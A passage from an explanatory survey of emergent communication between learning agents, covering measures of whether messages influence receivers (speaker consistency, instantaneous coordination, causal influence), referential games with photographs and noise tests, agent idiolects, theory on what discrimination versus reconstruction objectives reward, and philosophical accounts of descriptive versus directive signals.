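| Normal training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random symbols delivered instead of the messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and actions | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The rewards didn't suffer either. In the two-action game they averaged 1.42 with random symbols and 1.43 with normal training.

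The last two rows of the table show where the information came from. Normally, one network produced both the action and the message, with shared layers that branched only at the end. To choose good actions, the shared layers had to sort the games by which action was best. The message output took its input from the same layers, so even an untrained output tended to produce different symbols for different actions. With separate networks, most of the correlation disappeared.

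The agents seem to have ignored the messages because the messages were redundant. Lowe and colleagues trained small networks to predict the other agent's action, and the networks did about as well without the message, because the reward tables already contained the relevant information. The same pattern appeared when agents remembered the previous five rounds. They suspect this failure can occur whenever messages and actions share layers, which is a common design in reinforcement learning, but they don't claim that the failure itself is common.

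### Speaker consistency and instantaneous coordination

The quantity in the table is called *speaker consistency*. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues introduced it as a score between 0 and 1 in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), while Lowe and colleagues used the plain mutual information. A high value can be a by-product of the network's design, as we have just seen. A low value can also mislead, because a sender may report something it saw earlier that has no bearing on its own next action, or may have no next action at all, as in the two-door game.

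Jaques and colleagues also introduced *instantaneous coordination*, the mutual information between one agent's message and the other agent's next action. This measures only correlation, so it can be positive even when the receiver isn't listening. In the game with the window, it equals one bit although the receiver ignores the letters. Lowe and colleagues classify a positive value as sufficient evidence of listening, which seems too generous when both agents can see the same thing.

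Instantaneous coordination can also fail to detect that a receiver is using the messages. Lowe and colleagues imagine an agent that always announces its action truthfully and a partner that chooses the best reply. In a simplified version, the sender announces whether it will take the left or right door. A lamp tells the receiver whether to take the same door or the opposite one, and each case occurs in half the rounds. The receiver relies on the announcement every time, but averaged over all rounds, it goes left half the time after each announcement, so instantaneous coordination is zero.

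### Causal influence of communication

Lowe and colleagues therefore propose to change the message within a single game, while everything else the receiver observes stays the same. Their *causal influence of communication* (CIC) is

CIC = (1/T) Σᵢ Σₘ Σₐ pᵢ(m) · π(a | oᵢ, m) · log₂ [π(a | oᵢ, m) / pᵢ(a)],

where T is the number of test games and oᵢ is what the receiver observes in game i. The probability that the receiver takes action a after message m is π(a | oᵢ, m), and pᵢ(m) is the weight given to each message. The average over messages is pᵢ(a) = Σₘ pᵢ(m) · π(a | oᵢ, m), which describes how the receiver would act if it didn't know which message had come.

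A receiver that obeys a one-bit message might open the left door after A and the right door after B. If both letters are tried with equal weight, p(left) = p(right) = 1/2. Each letter then contributes ½ × log₂(1 / ½) = ½ bit, so CIC is 1 bit. A receiver that ignores the letters might open the left door 70 percent of the time. The probability of "left" is then 0.7 after A, after B and on average. Every ratio in the formula is 1 and every logarithm is 0, so CIC is 0.

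| Receiver | Instantaneous coordination | CIC |
|---|---|---|
| Obeys the letter | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Ignores the letter and cannot see the food | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the letter but sees the food through a window | 1 bit | 0 |
| Combines the announcement with the lamp | 0 | 1 bit |

Lowe and colleagues report values on a different scale. An ignored message scores zero by the formula, but their lowest possible value is the natural logarithm of the number of symbols, which is 1.386 for four symbols. Their average of 1.408 for the two-action games therefore indicates almost no influence.

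CIC depends heavily on how the messages are weighted. Lowe and colleagues take the weights from the sender's policy. But a well-trained sender that sees food on the left always sends A, so A gets all the weight in that game. The average over messages is then just the response to A, and CIC is zero even for a receiver that always does what the message says. Bouchacourt and Baroni (2019), in *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit*, describe a closely related problem. If one agent almost always sends u and the other repeats whatever it receives, nearly every exchange is the same, so the mutual information is tiny. It would be about 0.08 bits with u on 99 percent of rounds, compared with 1 bit if both symbols had equal weight. They therefore give all the alternative messages equal weight.

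### Effects that come later

CIC as defined above measures only a message's effect on the receiver's next action. Suppose an agent is in a corridor and receives a message that means "turn left at the far end". Its next step is forward whatever the message was, so the one-step influence is zero, even though the message determines where the agent ends up. The same problem arises when an instruction takes several symbols and the receiver acts only after the last one. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their own measures. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few alternative messages and comparing the receiver's behaviour over more steps, but they left this to future work.

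Influence may also be rare. Jaques and colleagues gave agents extra reward when their messages changed what others did, but an agent's influence still exceeded its own average in fewer than 10 percent of time steps. Instantaneous coordination was high in those moments but not over the whole episode, so an average can hide the few messages that matter.

Sometimes an early message matters only because it changes the other agent's reply, as a more recent experiment shows. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a slot number and another a table of codes, then asked the first for the code in that slot. They trained the channel with direct supervision, so the agents' language is not emergent, but the logic of the test is the same. Accuracy was 100 percent with a request followed by a reply. With a single exchange just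 before the answer, it was 10.8 percent, about the same as with no messages. The request contains no part of the answer, but it changes what the other agent looks up.

### Silencing, scrambling and replacing messages

Silencing the channel after training, by replacing messages with zeros, is easy, but the result is hard to interpret. Neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar inputs, so performance may drop simply because the receiver has never encountered a string of zeros. Lowe and colleagues recommend training one set of agents with a channel and another without, and comparing their rewards. This avoids the unfamiliar input, but Lazaridou and Baroni warn that the channel also adds capacity to the network, which might help the agents learn even if they never communicate. Scrambling the messages throughout training avoids both problems, because the network stays the same size and the receiver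 is trained on random symbols.

Researchers still compare rewards to test whether the receiver uses messages. *Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures positive listening by how much reward increases when communication is on. It also illustrates listening with a game in which one agent finds the prey and broadcasts a message, and a blind partner turns around and heads for the prey on the next step. Because the partner is blind, its turn suggests that it used the message, but replaying that step with a different message would be better evidence.

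The most informative replacement is usually a real message from another round, which looks normal to the receiver but has the wrong content. Gazzaev and colleagues tried this on science questions that required two facts, one held by each agent. Accuracy was 72.6 percent without messages, 80.8 percent with the right ones and 46.8 percent with messages from other questions. If receiving any message at all improved accuracy, the wrong messages should have helped too.

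Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, used the same replacement to separate the effect of receiving any message from the effect of its content. Their agents were language models that passed internal representations to each other instead of text. On one set of arithmetic problems, switching the channel on lowered accuracy by only 1 percentage point. But a message about a different problem lowered it by 6.2 points, and the right content restored 5.2 of them. Comparing accuracy only with the channel on and off would have suggested that the channel hardly mattered. On harder problems the channel added 15 points, of which 8.3 remained when the message was about a different problem. Zhang and Emu also found that messages could strongly change the receiver's predictions without improving its answers.

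### Changing the world

Lowe and colleagues advise researchers to change a feature of the environment in some tests and the message in others. In the two-door game, researchers can move the food before the sender looks. If the letter changes, the sender is signalling. They can also move the food after the letter has been sent. A receiver that relies on the letter will then open the wrong door, whereas a receiver with a window will open the right one. Finally, they can leave the food where it is and swap the letter.

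Gazzaev and colleagues changed a fact that only the sender had and left the receiver's information unchanged. The receiver changed its answer in 89.4 percent of cases, but gave the answer that fitted the new fact in only 72.9 percent. In 16.5 percent of cases, then, the receiver changed its answer to one that didn't fit, so the message evidently affected it without conveying the new fact.

In all of these tests, the analyst must hold constant everything else that might affect the receiver, including its memory. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026), which studies language models that exchange text, keeps the task and the earlier conversation fixed when it measures how a message affects the receiver's answer.

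### Fruit and tools

Bouchacourt and Baroni applied this kind of test to a game with two-way conversations. One agent gets a fruit and the other gets two tools, each described by a list of properties such as "has a pit" or "has a blade". The agents take turns either sending one of ten symbols or picking a tool, which ends the game. Both get a reward if the chosen tool is the better of the two for that fruit. The roles and the order of play are random, so each agent learns to play both parts.

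Some tools are better than others for most fruits, so agents can do well without talking. Without a communication channel, agents that remembered earlier turns picked the better tool 88.5 percent of the time. With a channel, they reached 97.4 percent, and 95.3 percent on kinds of fruit they had never seen.

To find out whether the messages were responsible, Bouchacourt and Baroni measured the *message effect*. They replaced a message an agent had sent with random alternatives and computed how much the other agent's next move would have changed. That move includes both whether the agent picks a tool and what it replies, so the measure also captures messages that only affect the reply. They counted a conversation as two-way if at least one message in each direction had an effect above a small threshold. This was true of 78 percent of games with a channel and 3.8 percent of games without one,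 in which the agents received only a fixed dummy symbol.

The agent with the fruit had more influence (3.0) than the agent with the tools (1.8). Bouchacourt and Baroni think this is because the agent with the tools usually makes the final choice, so it needs more information from its partner.

The agents also communicated without symbols. If the first tool had a round end, for example, the agent holding it might continue instead of choosing, and its partner could infer the shape because the game hadn't ended. Agents with memory did this even when they had no channel. With a channel, they used both methods, and only 78 percent of their conversations counted as two-way, compared with 88 percent for agents without memory. Substituting a symbol doesn't reveal information conveyed by the decision to keep playing, so the message effect underestimates how much the agents told each other.

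Influence alone doesn't reveal what the messages were about, so Bouchacourt and Baroni trained a classifier to guess the objects from the symbols. Given the whole conversation, the classifier identified the fruit 37 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for guesses based on how common each fruit was. It identified the two tools 31 and 24 percent of the time, compared with 9 and 8 percent. Most of the information about an object came from the agent that held it.

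### When each agent has its own code

Bouchacourt and Baroni then let an agent play against a copy of itself. Accuracy fell to 67 percent, well below that of agents without a channel. It should not have changed if the agent and its original partner had shared a language. Each agent had its own *idiolect*, a code that its partner could understand but the agent itself could not.

To check whether the two codes partly overlapped, Bouchacourt and Baroni trained the classifier on conversations in which agent A had the fruit and B had the tools, then tested it with the roles reversed. Its accuracy on the fruit fell from 42 percent to 7 percent, about the level of guessing, so what it had learned from one assignment of roles did not help it with the other.

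Agents can coordinate even when their idiolects are opposite. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, pairs of agents took turns as sender and receiver. The sender saw a red or green state, and the receiver had to open or close a switch without seeing the state. The sender never saw what the receiver did, and neither agent knew in advance which action suited which colour. All pairs learned to coordinate perfectly, but in about half of the cases the sender would have done the opposite on hearing its own signal. One agent might use A for red and B for green while its partner did the reverse, but each had learned to respond correctly to the other's signals.

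This complicates any measurement that assumes a single shared code. If those two agents speak equally often and an analyst pools their messages, A goes with red half the time and with green half the time. The mutual information between letters and colours is then zero, although each agent's own messages carry a full bit about the colour and its partner acts on every one of them. Because a letter's meaning depends on who sends it, measures of grounding have to treat each sender separately and, in games like Bouchacourt and Baroni's, each role as well.

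Agents can develop a common code when they learn in a larger group. Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019) found in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* that agents that had learned in pairs failed when playing with themselves, while those that had learned in groups of three or more played as well with themselves as with others. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, three agents also converged on shared readings, but only if every agent could interact with every other. When two of the three never met during training, they often ended up with opposite readings again, and most of these groups failed to recover even after 10,000 further rounds together.

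## Do agents that succeed with pictures talk about what the pictures show?

When agents succeed in a referential game with photographs, the message must usually have helped the receiver, but we can't tell from success alone what the message was about. A symbol that leads the receiver to choose a dog rather than a car might correspond to "dog", "the brown one" or "the one with more contrast". Much of the evidence comes from one game published in 2016 and from later attempts to repeat or improve it.

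### Photographs of 463 kinds of object

Lazaridou and colleagues collected 100 photographs of each of 463 kinds of object, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round they drew two kinds at random and one photograph of each. An existing object-recognition network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, for example 4,096 visual features, and the agents received only these lists. The sender always got the target's list first. The receiver got the two lists in random order, along with one symbol that the sender chose from a vocabulary of 10 or 100.

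One type of sender compared the two photographs feature by feature, and another was a general network that could combine them in any way. After 50,000 training games, the receivers picked the right photograph in 99 to 100 percent of rounds. The symbols also partly matched broad categories, with a purity of up to 46 percent, 27 points above chance.

The agents could still have been relying on accidental details of the photographs they shared. In a second version of the game, Lazaridou and colleagues therefore gave them different photographs of the same two kinds of object, so that the sender might get a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The agents still succeeded in 92 to 100 percent of rounds, and purity rose slightly:

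| Sender and vocabulary | Purity with the same photographs (points above chance) | Purity with different photographs (points above chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Feature by feature, 100 symbols | 41% (23) | 45% (21) |
| Feature by feature, 10 symbols | 32% (17) | 37% (19) |
| General network, 100 symbols | 19% (15) | 23% (7) |
| General network, 10 symbols | 21% (15) | 28% (12) |

Lazaridou and colleagues took the increase as a sign that the agents now relied on general properties of the objects. But the margin over chance grew in only one of the four cases. Purity rose much further, to 70 percent, when the researchers also taught the sender the ordinary names of 100 kinds of object, but those names came from people.

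The success rates suggest that the symbols weren't just names for categories. The general network used only two symbols in most settings. If the symbol depended only on the target, two random objects would get the same symbol at least half the time, and the receiver would then have to guess. Even a perfect receiver would be right in only about 75 percent of rounds, but these agents reached 99 percent with the same photographs and 92 percent with different ones. The sender's choice of symbol must therefore have depended on the other photograph too. With ten symbols that depended only on the target, agents could reach at most about 95 percent, and the agents that used ten symbols reached 100.

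### Agents that agree with each other but not with the picture

Bouchacourt and Baroni repeated both games in 2018 with the sender that compares feature by feature, using 100 random starting points for each game. They expected successful agents to preserve the similarities in their input, since the features already separated dogs from cars quite well. They checked this with representational similarity analysis, which compares how two systems rank the similarity of the same images.

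In the game with the same photographs, 96 of the 100 pairs learned to communicate. In these pairs, the sender's and receiver's internal representations had a correlation of 0.98 with each other, but each had a correlation of only 0.33 with the input. In the four pairs that failed, the representations correlated more with the input (0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver) and less with each other (0.39).

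As this drift occurred, photographs of the same kind of object became less similar to each other inside the agents. In the input, two photographs of the same kind were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair, but in the sender this fell to 0.57. Two photographs of avocados went from a similarity of 0.82 to −0.27, while a cabin in a field and a telephone went from 0.02 to 0.94. This counts against the explanation that the agents stopped representing the differences between dogs, for example, because they never had to distinguish one dog from another. If they had, photographs of the same kind should have become more similar.

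The results were less extreme when the agents got different photographs. Only 19 of the 100 pairs learned this game, and in those pairs the agents' representations correlated at 0.90 with each other and about 0.4 with the input. Photographs of the same kind still became less similar, but photographs from the same broad category, such as furniture, became slightly more similar than they were in the input. The representations of the pairs that failed were no closer to the input than those of the pairs that succeeded, so drift doesn't distinguish success from failure in this version.

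Other experiments confirm that agreement between agents is poor evidence of grounding. In *Emergence of Linguistic Communication from Referential Games with Symbolic and Pixel Input*, Lazaridou, Hermann and colleagues also found that the agents' representations correlated at 0.62 to 0.85 when communication succeeded, compared with 0.15 when it failed. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026), the agents have different vision systems, and a listener normally checks each proposed message against its own perception of the image. When listeners accepted every proposal instead, the agents' messages still agreed closely, but the number of distinct messages fell from about 91 to between three and four, and success at finding the right image from the other agent's message fell from 62 to 16 percent.

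Agents can also converge while keeping a good representation of what they see. In *Mutual Influence between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, Ohmer, Marino and colleagues (2021) trained agents on pictures of coloured shapes. If the messages divided the objects by certain attributes, the agents came to represent those attributes more accurately, and their representations became more alike. But the agents kept practising object classification during the game, so communication wasn't the only influence on their vision.

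### Success on random noise

For the noise test mentioned earlier, Bouchacourt and Baroni replaced each list of visual features with a list of random numbers. These are the average success rates, where guessing would give 50 percent:

| Trained on | Tested on the same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

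A simple rule could produce this result. The sender might send A if feature 12 is higher in the target than in the other item, and B if it is lower. The receiver picks the item with the higher value when it gets A and the lower value when it gets B. This works for any two lists of numbers that differ in feature 12, whether they come from photographs or a random number generator.

Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents had not extracted any information about kinds of object. That seems too strong. The features came from one of the top layers of an object-recognition network, so feature 12 might be high for furry things. A rule based on feature 12 would then separate dogs from cars by their fur and still work on noise. Success on noise shows that the code can work without objects, but not that the messages carry no information about objects when the pictures contain them.

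The game with different photographs also limits how arbitrary the code can be. The agents had no photograph in common but succeeded 83 percent of the time, so they must have relied on something that photographs of the same kind of object tend to share. That could be a typical background, such as grass behind cows, rather than the cows themselves.

Bouchacourt and Baroni also drew 1,000 pairs of noise inputs and gave each pair to the sender twice, switching the target the second time. The sender's preferred symbol changed for more than 99 percent of the pairs. They took this as evidence that the sender compares the two inputs instead of describing the target by itself.

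Swapping the target is a weak test with a large vocabulary, though. A sender that gave each item a fixed name would also change its symbol whenever the two items had different names, which would happen 99 percent of the time with 100 equally common names but only half the time with two. But Bouchacourt and Baroni report the same general patterns for vocabularies of 2 to 1,000 symbols. This result and the 99 percent success rate of Lazaridou and colleagues' two-symbol senders make relative comparison the most plausible account. A more direct test would replace only the other item, because a symbol that changed then couldn't be a name for the target.

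If the code is relative, agents might label the same photograph of a dog A when it appears next to a car and B when it appears next to a bear. A dictionary that pairs symbols with kinds of object could not describe such a code, but a list of comparisons might. People also use relative descriptions, such as "the taller one", and these still refer to the world. It is unclear whether the agents' comparisons involve anything a person would recognise.

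### What the objective rewards

*Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication* (Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues, 2024) traces the problem to how the game is scored. It compares the referential game, which it calls discrimination, with a reconstruction game in which the error is the squared distance between the receiver's answer and the target.

If there are fewer messages than inputs, some inputs must share a message. Ben Zion and colleagues call a code *semantically consistent* if inputs with the same message are on average more alike than inputs in general. Formally,

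Σₘ P(m) · Var[X | m] < Var[X].

X is an input written as a list of numbers, P(m) is how often the sender uses message m, and Var[X | m] is the variance of the inputs that get this message. The left side is therefore the average variance among inputs that get the same message.

In the reconstruction game, the receiver's best answer to a message is the average of all inputs for which the sender uses that message. The remaining error equals the left side of the inequality. The agents can reduce it only by giving the same message to inputs that are closer together, as the standard clustering method k-means does with its clusters.

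In the discrimination game, the receiver can rule out every candidate that would have received a different message. With one distractor, it has to guess only when both candidates share a message, so the best possible failure rate is

½ Σₘ P(m)².

The formula depends only on how often the sender uses each message, so it makes no difference which inputs share a message. The sender does best by using all messages equally often.

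Ben Zion and colleagues give an example with twelve equally likely inputs, the whole numbers from −6 to 6 without zero, and six messages. One code gives k and −k the same message, so that 6 goes with −6. A more intuitive code would pair neighbours, such as 5 with 6 and −5 with −6. In both codes, the distractor shares the target's message one time in six, and the receiver then guesses correctly half the time:

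| Code | Success in discrimination | Average squared error in reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| k and −k share a message | 11/12 | 15.17 |
| Neighbours share a message | 11/12 | 0.25 |

With the first code, the best reconstruction is always 0, so the message does not help the receiver reconstruct the number. The variance among numbers that share a message equals the total variance, so the code is not semantically consistent. A code that paired the twelve numbers at random would also succeed at discrimination 11 times out of 12.

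The example also shows a weakness in the definition. The first code conveys how far a number is from zero, but it fails the test because Ben Zion and colleagues measure similarity by the distance between inputs, and 6 is far from −6. They acknowledge that their results depend on this distance reflecting a difference in meaning. A code grounded in a property that this distance doesn't capture could still fail the test.

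The theorems rest on further assumptions. For reconstruction, every optimal code is semantically consistent if the receiver can learn any rule from messages to answers and at least one semantically consistent code is available to the sender. This is no longer guaranteed if only the exact item counts as correct, because near misses then get no credit. For discrimination, Ben Zion and colleagues also assume an unrestricted receiver and draw the distractors independently. They prove only that some games have optimal codes that are not semantically consistent, which doesn't mean that trained agents will end up with such a code.

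*Spatial meaningfulness* is a stricter property that also covers messages that are similar but not identical. If two four-symbol messages differ in one position, for instance, their inputs should tend to be alike too. Writing S(x) for the message about input x, the condition is

E[‖x₁ − x₂‖² given ‖S(x₁) − S(x₂)‖ ≤ ε] < E[‖x₁ − x₂‖²]

for every positive ε up to the smallest distance between two different messages. E stands for the average over random pairs of inputs.

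Here the theorem for reconstruction no longer assumes an unrestricted receiver. It assumes instead that a small change in the message changes the receiver's answer only by a limited amount, and that the receiver's largest error is at most a quarter of the average error of the best receiver that always gives the same answer. Any sender that is optimal for such a receiver is spatially meaningful. The same is not true for discrimination, where the code that pairs k with −k is a counterexample even under the corresponding conditions.

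### Trained agents compared with the theory

Ben Zion and colleagues tested these ideas on computer-generated pictures of single shapes and on handwritten digits. Each message had four positions, with ten possible symbols for each. To measure semantic consistency, they computed the variance among pictures that shared a message and compared it with the variance after shuffling the pictures among the messages. They also had all agents choose the target from 41 candidates. For the reconstruction agents, the candidate closest to the receiver's reconstruction counted as the choice.

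| Pictures and training game | Correct choices | Different messages used | Variance within messages, compared with shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, reconstruction | 32% | 307 | 48% lower |
| Shapes, discrimination | 62% | 252 | 18% lower |
| Digits, reconstruction | 88% | 2,524 | 64% lower |
| Digits, discrimination | 79% | 402 | 31% lower |

As predicted, agents trained to reconstruct pictures developed codes that grouped similar pictures more strongly than those of agents trained to discriminate between them. On the shapes, the reconstruction agents were only half as good at picking out the target, so success at discrimination was a poor guide to how well a code grouped similar pictures.

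Although their objective didn't require it, the discrimination agents also grouped similar pictures to some extent, much as untrained agents do. They used fewer messages than the reconstruction agents, although the theory implies that they should benefit from using as many as possible. Ben Zion and colleagues don't explain this discrepancy. Their measure may favour the reconstruction agents, because it calculates the distances between pictures using a network they trained to reconstruct those same pictures.

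The experiments don't settle whether reconstruction leads to spatial meaningfulness. Ben Zion and colleagues grouped related messages into clusters and measured the variance within each cluster. Compared with shuffling, reconstruction reduced the variance by 4.4 percent on the shapes, and discrimination reduced it by 2.9 percent. On the digits, discrimination reduced it more, by 9.2 percent compared with 6.8 percent for reconstruction.

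Ben Zion and colleagues see their theory as support for the noise result, but it only partly explains that result. In their model the sender sees only the target, whereas Bouchacourt and Baroni's sender saw both items and apparently compared them. But in both setups the agents are rewarded for telling items apart, and they can use any difference between the items to do so.

### Was the original game too easy?

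Almost any difference is enough to separate two unrelated photographs. The agents may therefore have succeeded on noise because the game was easy, and a harder game might force them to communicate about objects. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, tested a much harder version. The sender saw only the target and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 2,048, which the receiver used to find the target among 128 photographs. The agents learned to process images from scratch on 1.3 million photographs.

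In some runs, sender and receiver got exactly the same image of the target. In others, Dessì and colleagues cropped, recoloured and blurred each agent's copy at random, so that the two no longer shared the same pixels. They also varied whether the agents had separate vision networks or shared one. The noise test used images made of random pixels, and guessing would give 0.8 percent:

| Training | New photographs | Photographs of unfamiliar categories | Noise |
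|---|---|---|---|
| Identical images, separate vision networks | 91.2% | 90.8% | 43.4% |
| Identical images, shared vision network | 92.8% | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Altered images, separate vision networks | 81.5% | 72.0% | 0.8% |
| Altered images, shared vision network | 82.2% | 73.7% | 0.8% |

Agents trained on identical images did very well on noise even with 127 distractors, so adding distractors did not solve the problem. Altering the images did, probably because the agents could no longer rely on exact pixel values, but it also somewhat reduced their accuracy on photographs.

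Dessì and colleagues point out that an agent might fail on noise simply because noise is unlike anything it has seen, so failure doesn't establish that its symbols refer to objects. They also compared the symbols with the categories of the photographs, using mutual information on a scale from 0 to 1. Agents with altered images and separate vision networks scored 0.58, about the same as a standard clustering method (0.59). For the agents that scored 84.7 percent on noise, the association between symbols and categories was not significantly different from chance.

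The photographs that prompted the most common symbols give a better idea of what the agents trained on altered images were communicating. Some symbols went with birds on branches, dogs indoors or things that glow in the dark. People can recognise these groups, even though English has no single word for them. The groups also help to explain why the agents could communicate about unfamiliar categories, which included other birds and other glowing things.

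Dessì and colleagues also found some evidence that the original game was too easy. They retrained the sender that compares photographs feature by feature, now with 127 distractors and identical images. It had done well on noise in the game with one distractor, but now it performed at chance. However, its accuracy on photographs was only 31 percent, and the researchers had also changed the image-recognition network, so the number of distractors may not be the only reason. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (2023) also reports chance performance on noise for agents whose vision networks were trained before they learned to communicate.

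Agents in newer systems can still succeed on noise, however. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) gave agents a recent vision network and pairs of photographs from the same category. The agents did better than chance on noise, and their representations moved closer to each other and away from the input. This drift also occurred with two other vision networks and with 42 combinations of vocabulary size and message length. The sender saw only the target in this game, so the effect doesn't require a sender that compares two items.

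Kouwenhoven and colleagues then changed the training objective to penalize any loss of similarity between the two agents' representations, or between either agent's representations and the input. This stopped the drift, but the agents still did better than chance on noise. A representation can stay faithful to the picture even if the message built from it uses only superficial differences.

The penalty also did not help the agents tell apart harder pairs of pictures, such as a tree smashed into a car and a car smashed into a tree. To do this reliably, they would need to communicate how the objects are related. Without the penalty, they did about as well on such pairs as on noise. Topographic similarity, the tendency of similar pictures to get similar messages, still rose with the penalty. In ordinary training, this measure also had a correlation of 0.84 with the similarity between the two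 agents' representations. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore warn that changes in topographic similarity may partly reflect how similar the agents' representations have become.

Some ways of making a game harder could even make messages less informative about an object's category. Ben Zion and colleagues note that if all the distractors share the target's category, naming that category is useless. The sender does better by using different messages for different members of the category.

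### Scenes with several objects

In real scenes, a description has to single out one object among others that may share its colour, size or shape. In *Learning to Refer*, Künkele and Dobnik (2025) studied this by extending CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple three-dimensional objects. The sender received a separate image of each object, with the target first. The receiver saw the whole scene and had to mark the region around the target. The score was the share of probability the receiver assigned to the correct region.

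Künkele and Dobnik created three sets of 10,000 scenes. Two of them contained either two or five objects, and the sender might need to combine attributes, as in "large purple cylinder". In the third, the target had the same size and shape as the six to nine other objects and differed from them only in colour. They trained agents with many combinations of message length and vocabulary size, and compared them with a receiver that got random messages:

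| Scene | Random messages | Best agents | Combinations that beat random messages | Receiver given English descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects | 62% | 96% | Almost all | 95% |
| Five objects | 50% | 84% | 8 of 30 | 92% |
| Seven to ten objects, target differs in colour | 42% | 68% | 2 | 95% |

The scores with random messages are high because the scenes themselves contained clues to the target. Picking one of seven to ten objects at random would be right at most 14 percent of the time. The target was always unique, while other objects could be identical to each other, so the receiver may have learned to look for the odd one out. A score of 60 percent could therefore mean successful communication in one set of scenes and none in another.

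Agents failed most often on the third set, even though a word for each colour would in principle be enough. When Künkele and Dobnik trained the sender's network to describe these scenes in English, it got 93 percent of the descriptions exactly right, and the receiver's network did well at acting on descriptions when it learned from English. The agents seem to have had trouble inventing a shared code for distinctions that each of them could learn separately.

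The best agents clearly outperformed the baseline with random messages, so their receivers must have been using the sender's messages. Künkele and Dobnik leave the analysis of those messages to future work. The receiver tended to confuse the target with objects that shared several of its attributes. These errors might mean that the messages concern attributes, but they could equally come from the receiver's vision, since objects with the same size and shape also look alike.

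## Can a message that tells the receiver what to do also describe the world?

In the games with pictures, the receiver only had to point at something. If the receiver has to move, a message could describe where the goal is or tell the receiver which way to go. Imagine a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. The receiver always starts in cell 3, and the goal is equally likely to be in cell 1 or cell 5. Only the sender sees the goal. The sender sends A for cell 1 and B for cell 5, and the receiver goes left after A and right after B.

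"The goal is at 1" and "go left" are equally good translations of A. As in the two-door game, each state has exactly one best act, so the letters carry 1 bit about the goal and 1 bit about the direction. Recording more rounds doesn't show which translation is right, and neither does replacing A with B, because the receiver would then go right under either translation. Franke (2012), in *On assertoric and directive signals and the evolution of dynamic meaning*, describes the signals that evolve in Lewis's games as apparent "hybrids between assertions and directives".

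### Who works out what to do

Lewis recognised the ambiguity in 1969 and suggested looking at which player has to deliberate. Huttegger (2007) summarises the proposal in *Evolutionary Explanations of Indicatives and Imperatives*. A signal is indicative if only the receiver has to deliberate, and imperative if only the sender does. If both descriptions fit, the signal is neutral. A doctor usually works out what a patient needs and then gives an instruction, whereas someone about to make a decision would rather have the relevant facts. In the corridor there is hardly anything to deliberate about, so A is neutral.

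Huttegger thinks some animal signals are imperatives, which tell the receiver what to do, and others are indicatives, which describe the world. Vervet monkeys usually run up a tree at once when they hear the alarm call for leopards, but they stand up and look around after the call for snakes. California ground squirrels seem to have one call for birds of prey and another for predators on the ground, but they sometimes use the first for a ground predator that is already close and the second for a bird that is still far away. Huttegger suggests that the squirrels' first call is an imperative for emergencies and the second is an indicative for threats that leave time to think.

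Huttegger added deliberation to the signalling game. In one of two states, the players win only if the sender deliberates and the receiver performs the right act without deliberating. In the other state, the receiver has to deliberate and the sender must not. Each player has 16 strategies, and 54 pairs of strategies are equilibria. Only two of these are strict, meaning a player who changes strategy alone always does worse. In both, one signal is imperative and the other indicative. Huttegger simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and all of them reached one of these two equilibria. In another version, players got half the reward if the wrong player deliberated. About 80 percent of populations still developed one signal of each kind, and in the rest the same player always deliberated.

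The payoffs already specify who should deliberate in each state, so the simulations show that evolution can find such a division of labour but don't explain why a situation would call for it. Kevin Zollman objected in 2011 that the two signals still carry perfect information about both the state and the act, although an indicative should leave the act open and an imperative should leave the state open. Chen (2025), in *Marking Indicatives and Imperatives*, reports Franke's methodological objection that linguists in the field don't identify imperatives by finding out whether anyone deliberated. Chen notes that this objection has less force against an account of animal signals. It also has less force against an account of artificial agents' signals, since researchers can at least study which network turns a goal into a route.

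### Signals that do both jobs

Perhaps there is no fact about whether A is a description or an instruction. Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that simple signals are both, and names them after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end. She starts from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can serve as a shopping list or an inventory. If a shopping list doesn't match the contents of the bag, the contents are wrong, but if an inventory doesn't match, the list is wrong.

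When a hen finds food, its call brings the chicks to the food. According to Millikan, the call is directive because its function is to make the chicks come and eat. It is also descriptive, because it can only perform this function properly if there is food there. The call presumably leads directly to action, without the chicks first forming a belief about food, combining it with a desire to eat and deciding to go. Millikan therefore considers such signals more primitive than pure descriptions, which a creature has to combine with a goal, or pure instructions, which it has to combine with facts.

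This fits the first corridor well. If the goal is not at 1 when the sender sends A, the signal is false and the instruction is bad advice. Artiga objects in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that Millikan's theory makes every representation both descriptive and directive. In theories like Millikan's, a representation always stands between a sender and a receiver. The receiver has the function of producing some effect, and a certain state of the world explains why producing it has been useful. If the state is enough for descriptive content and the effect is enough for directive content, every representation must have both. The theory then can't explain how pure descriptions and pure instructions developed, though offering such an explanation was one of its main attractions.

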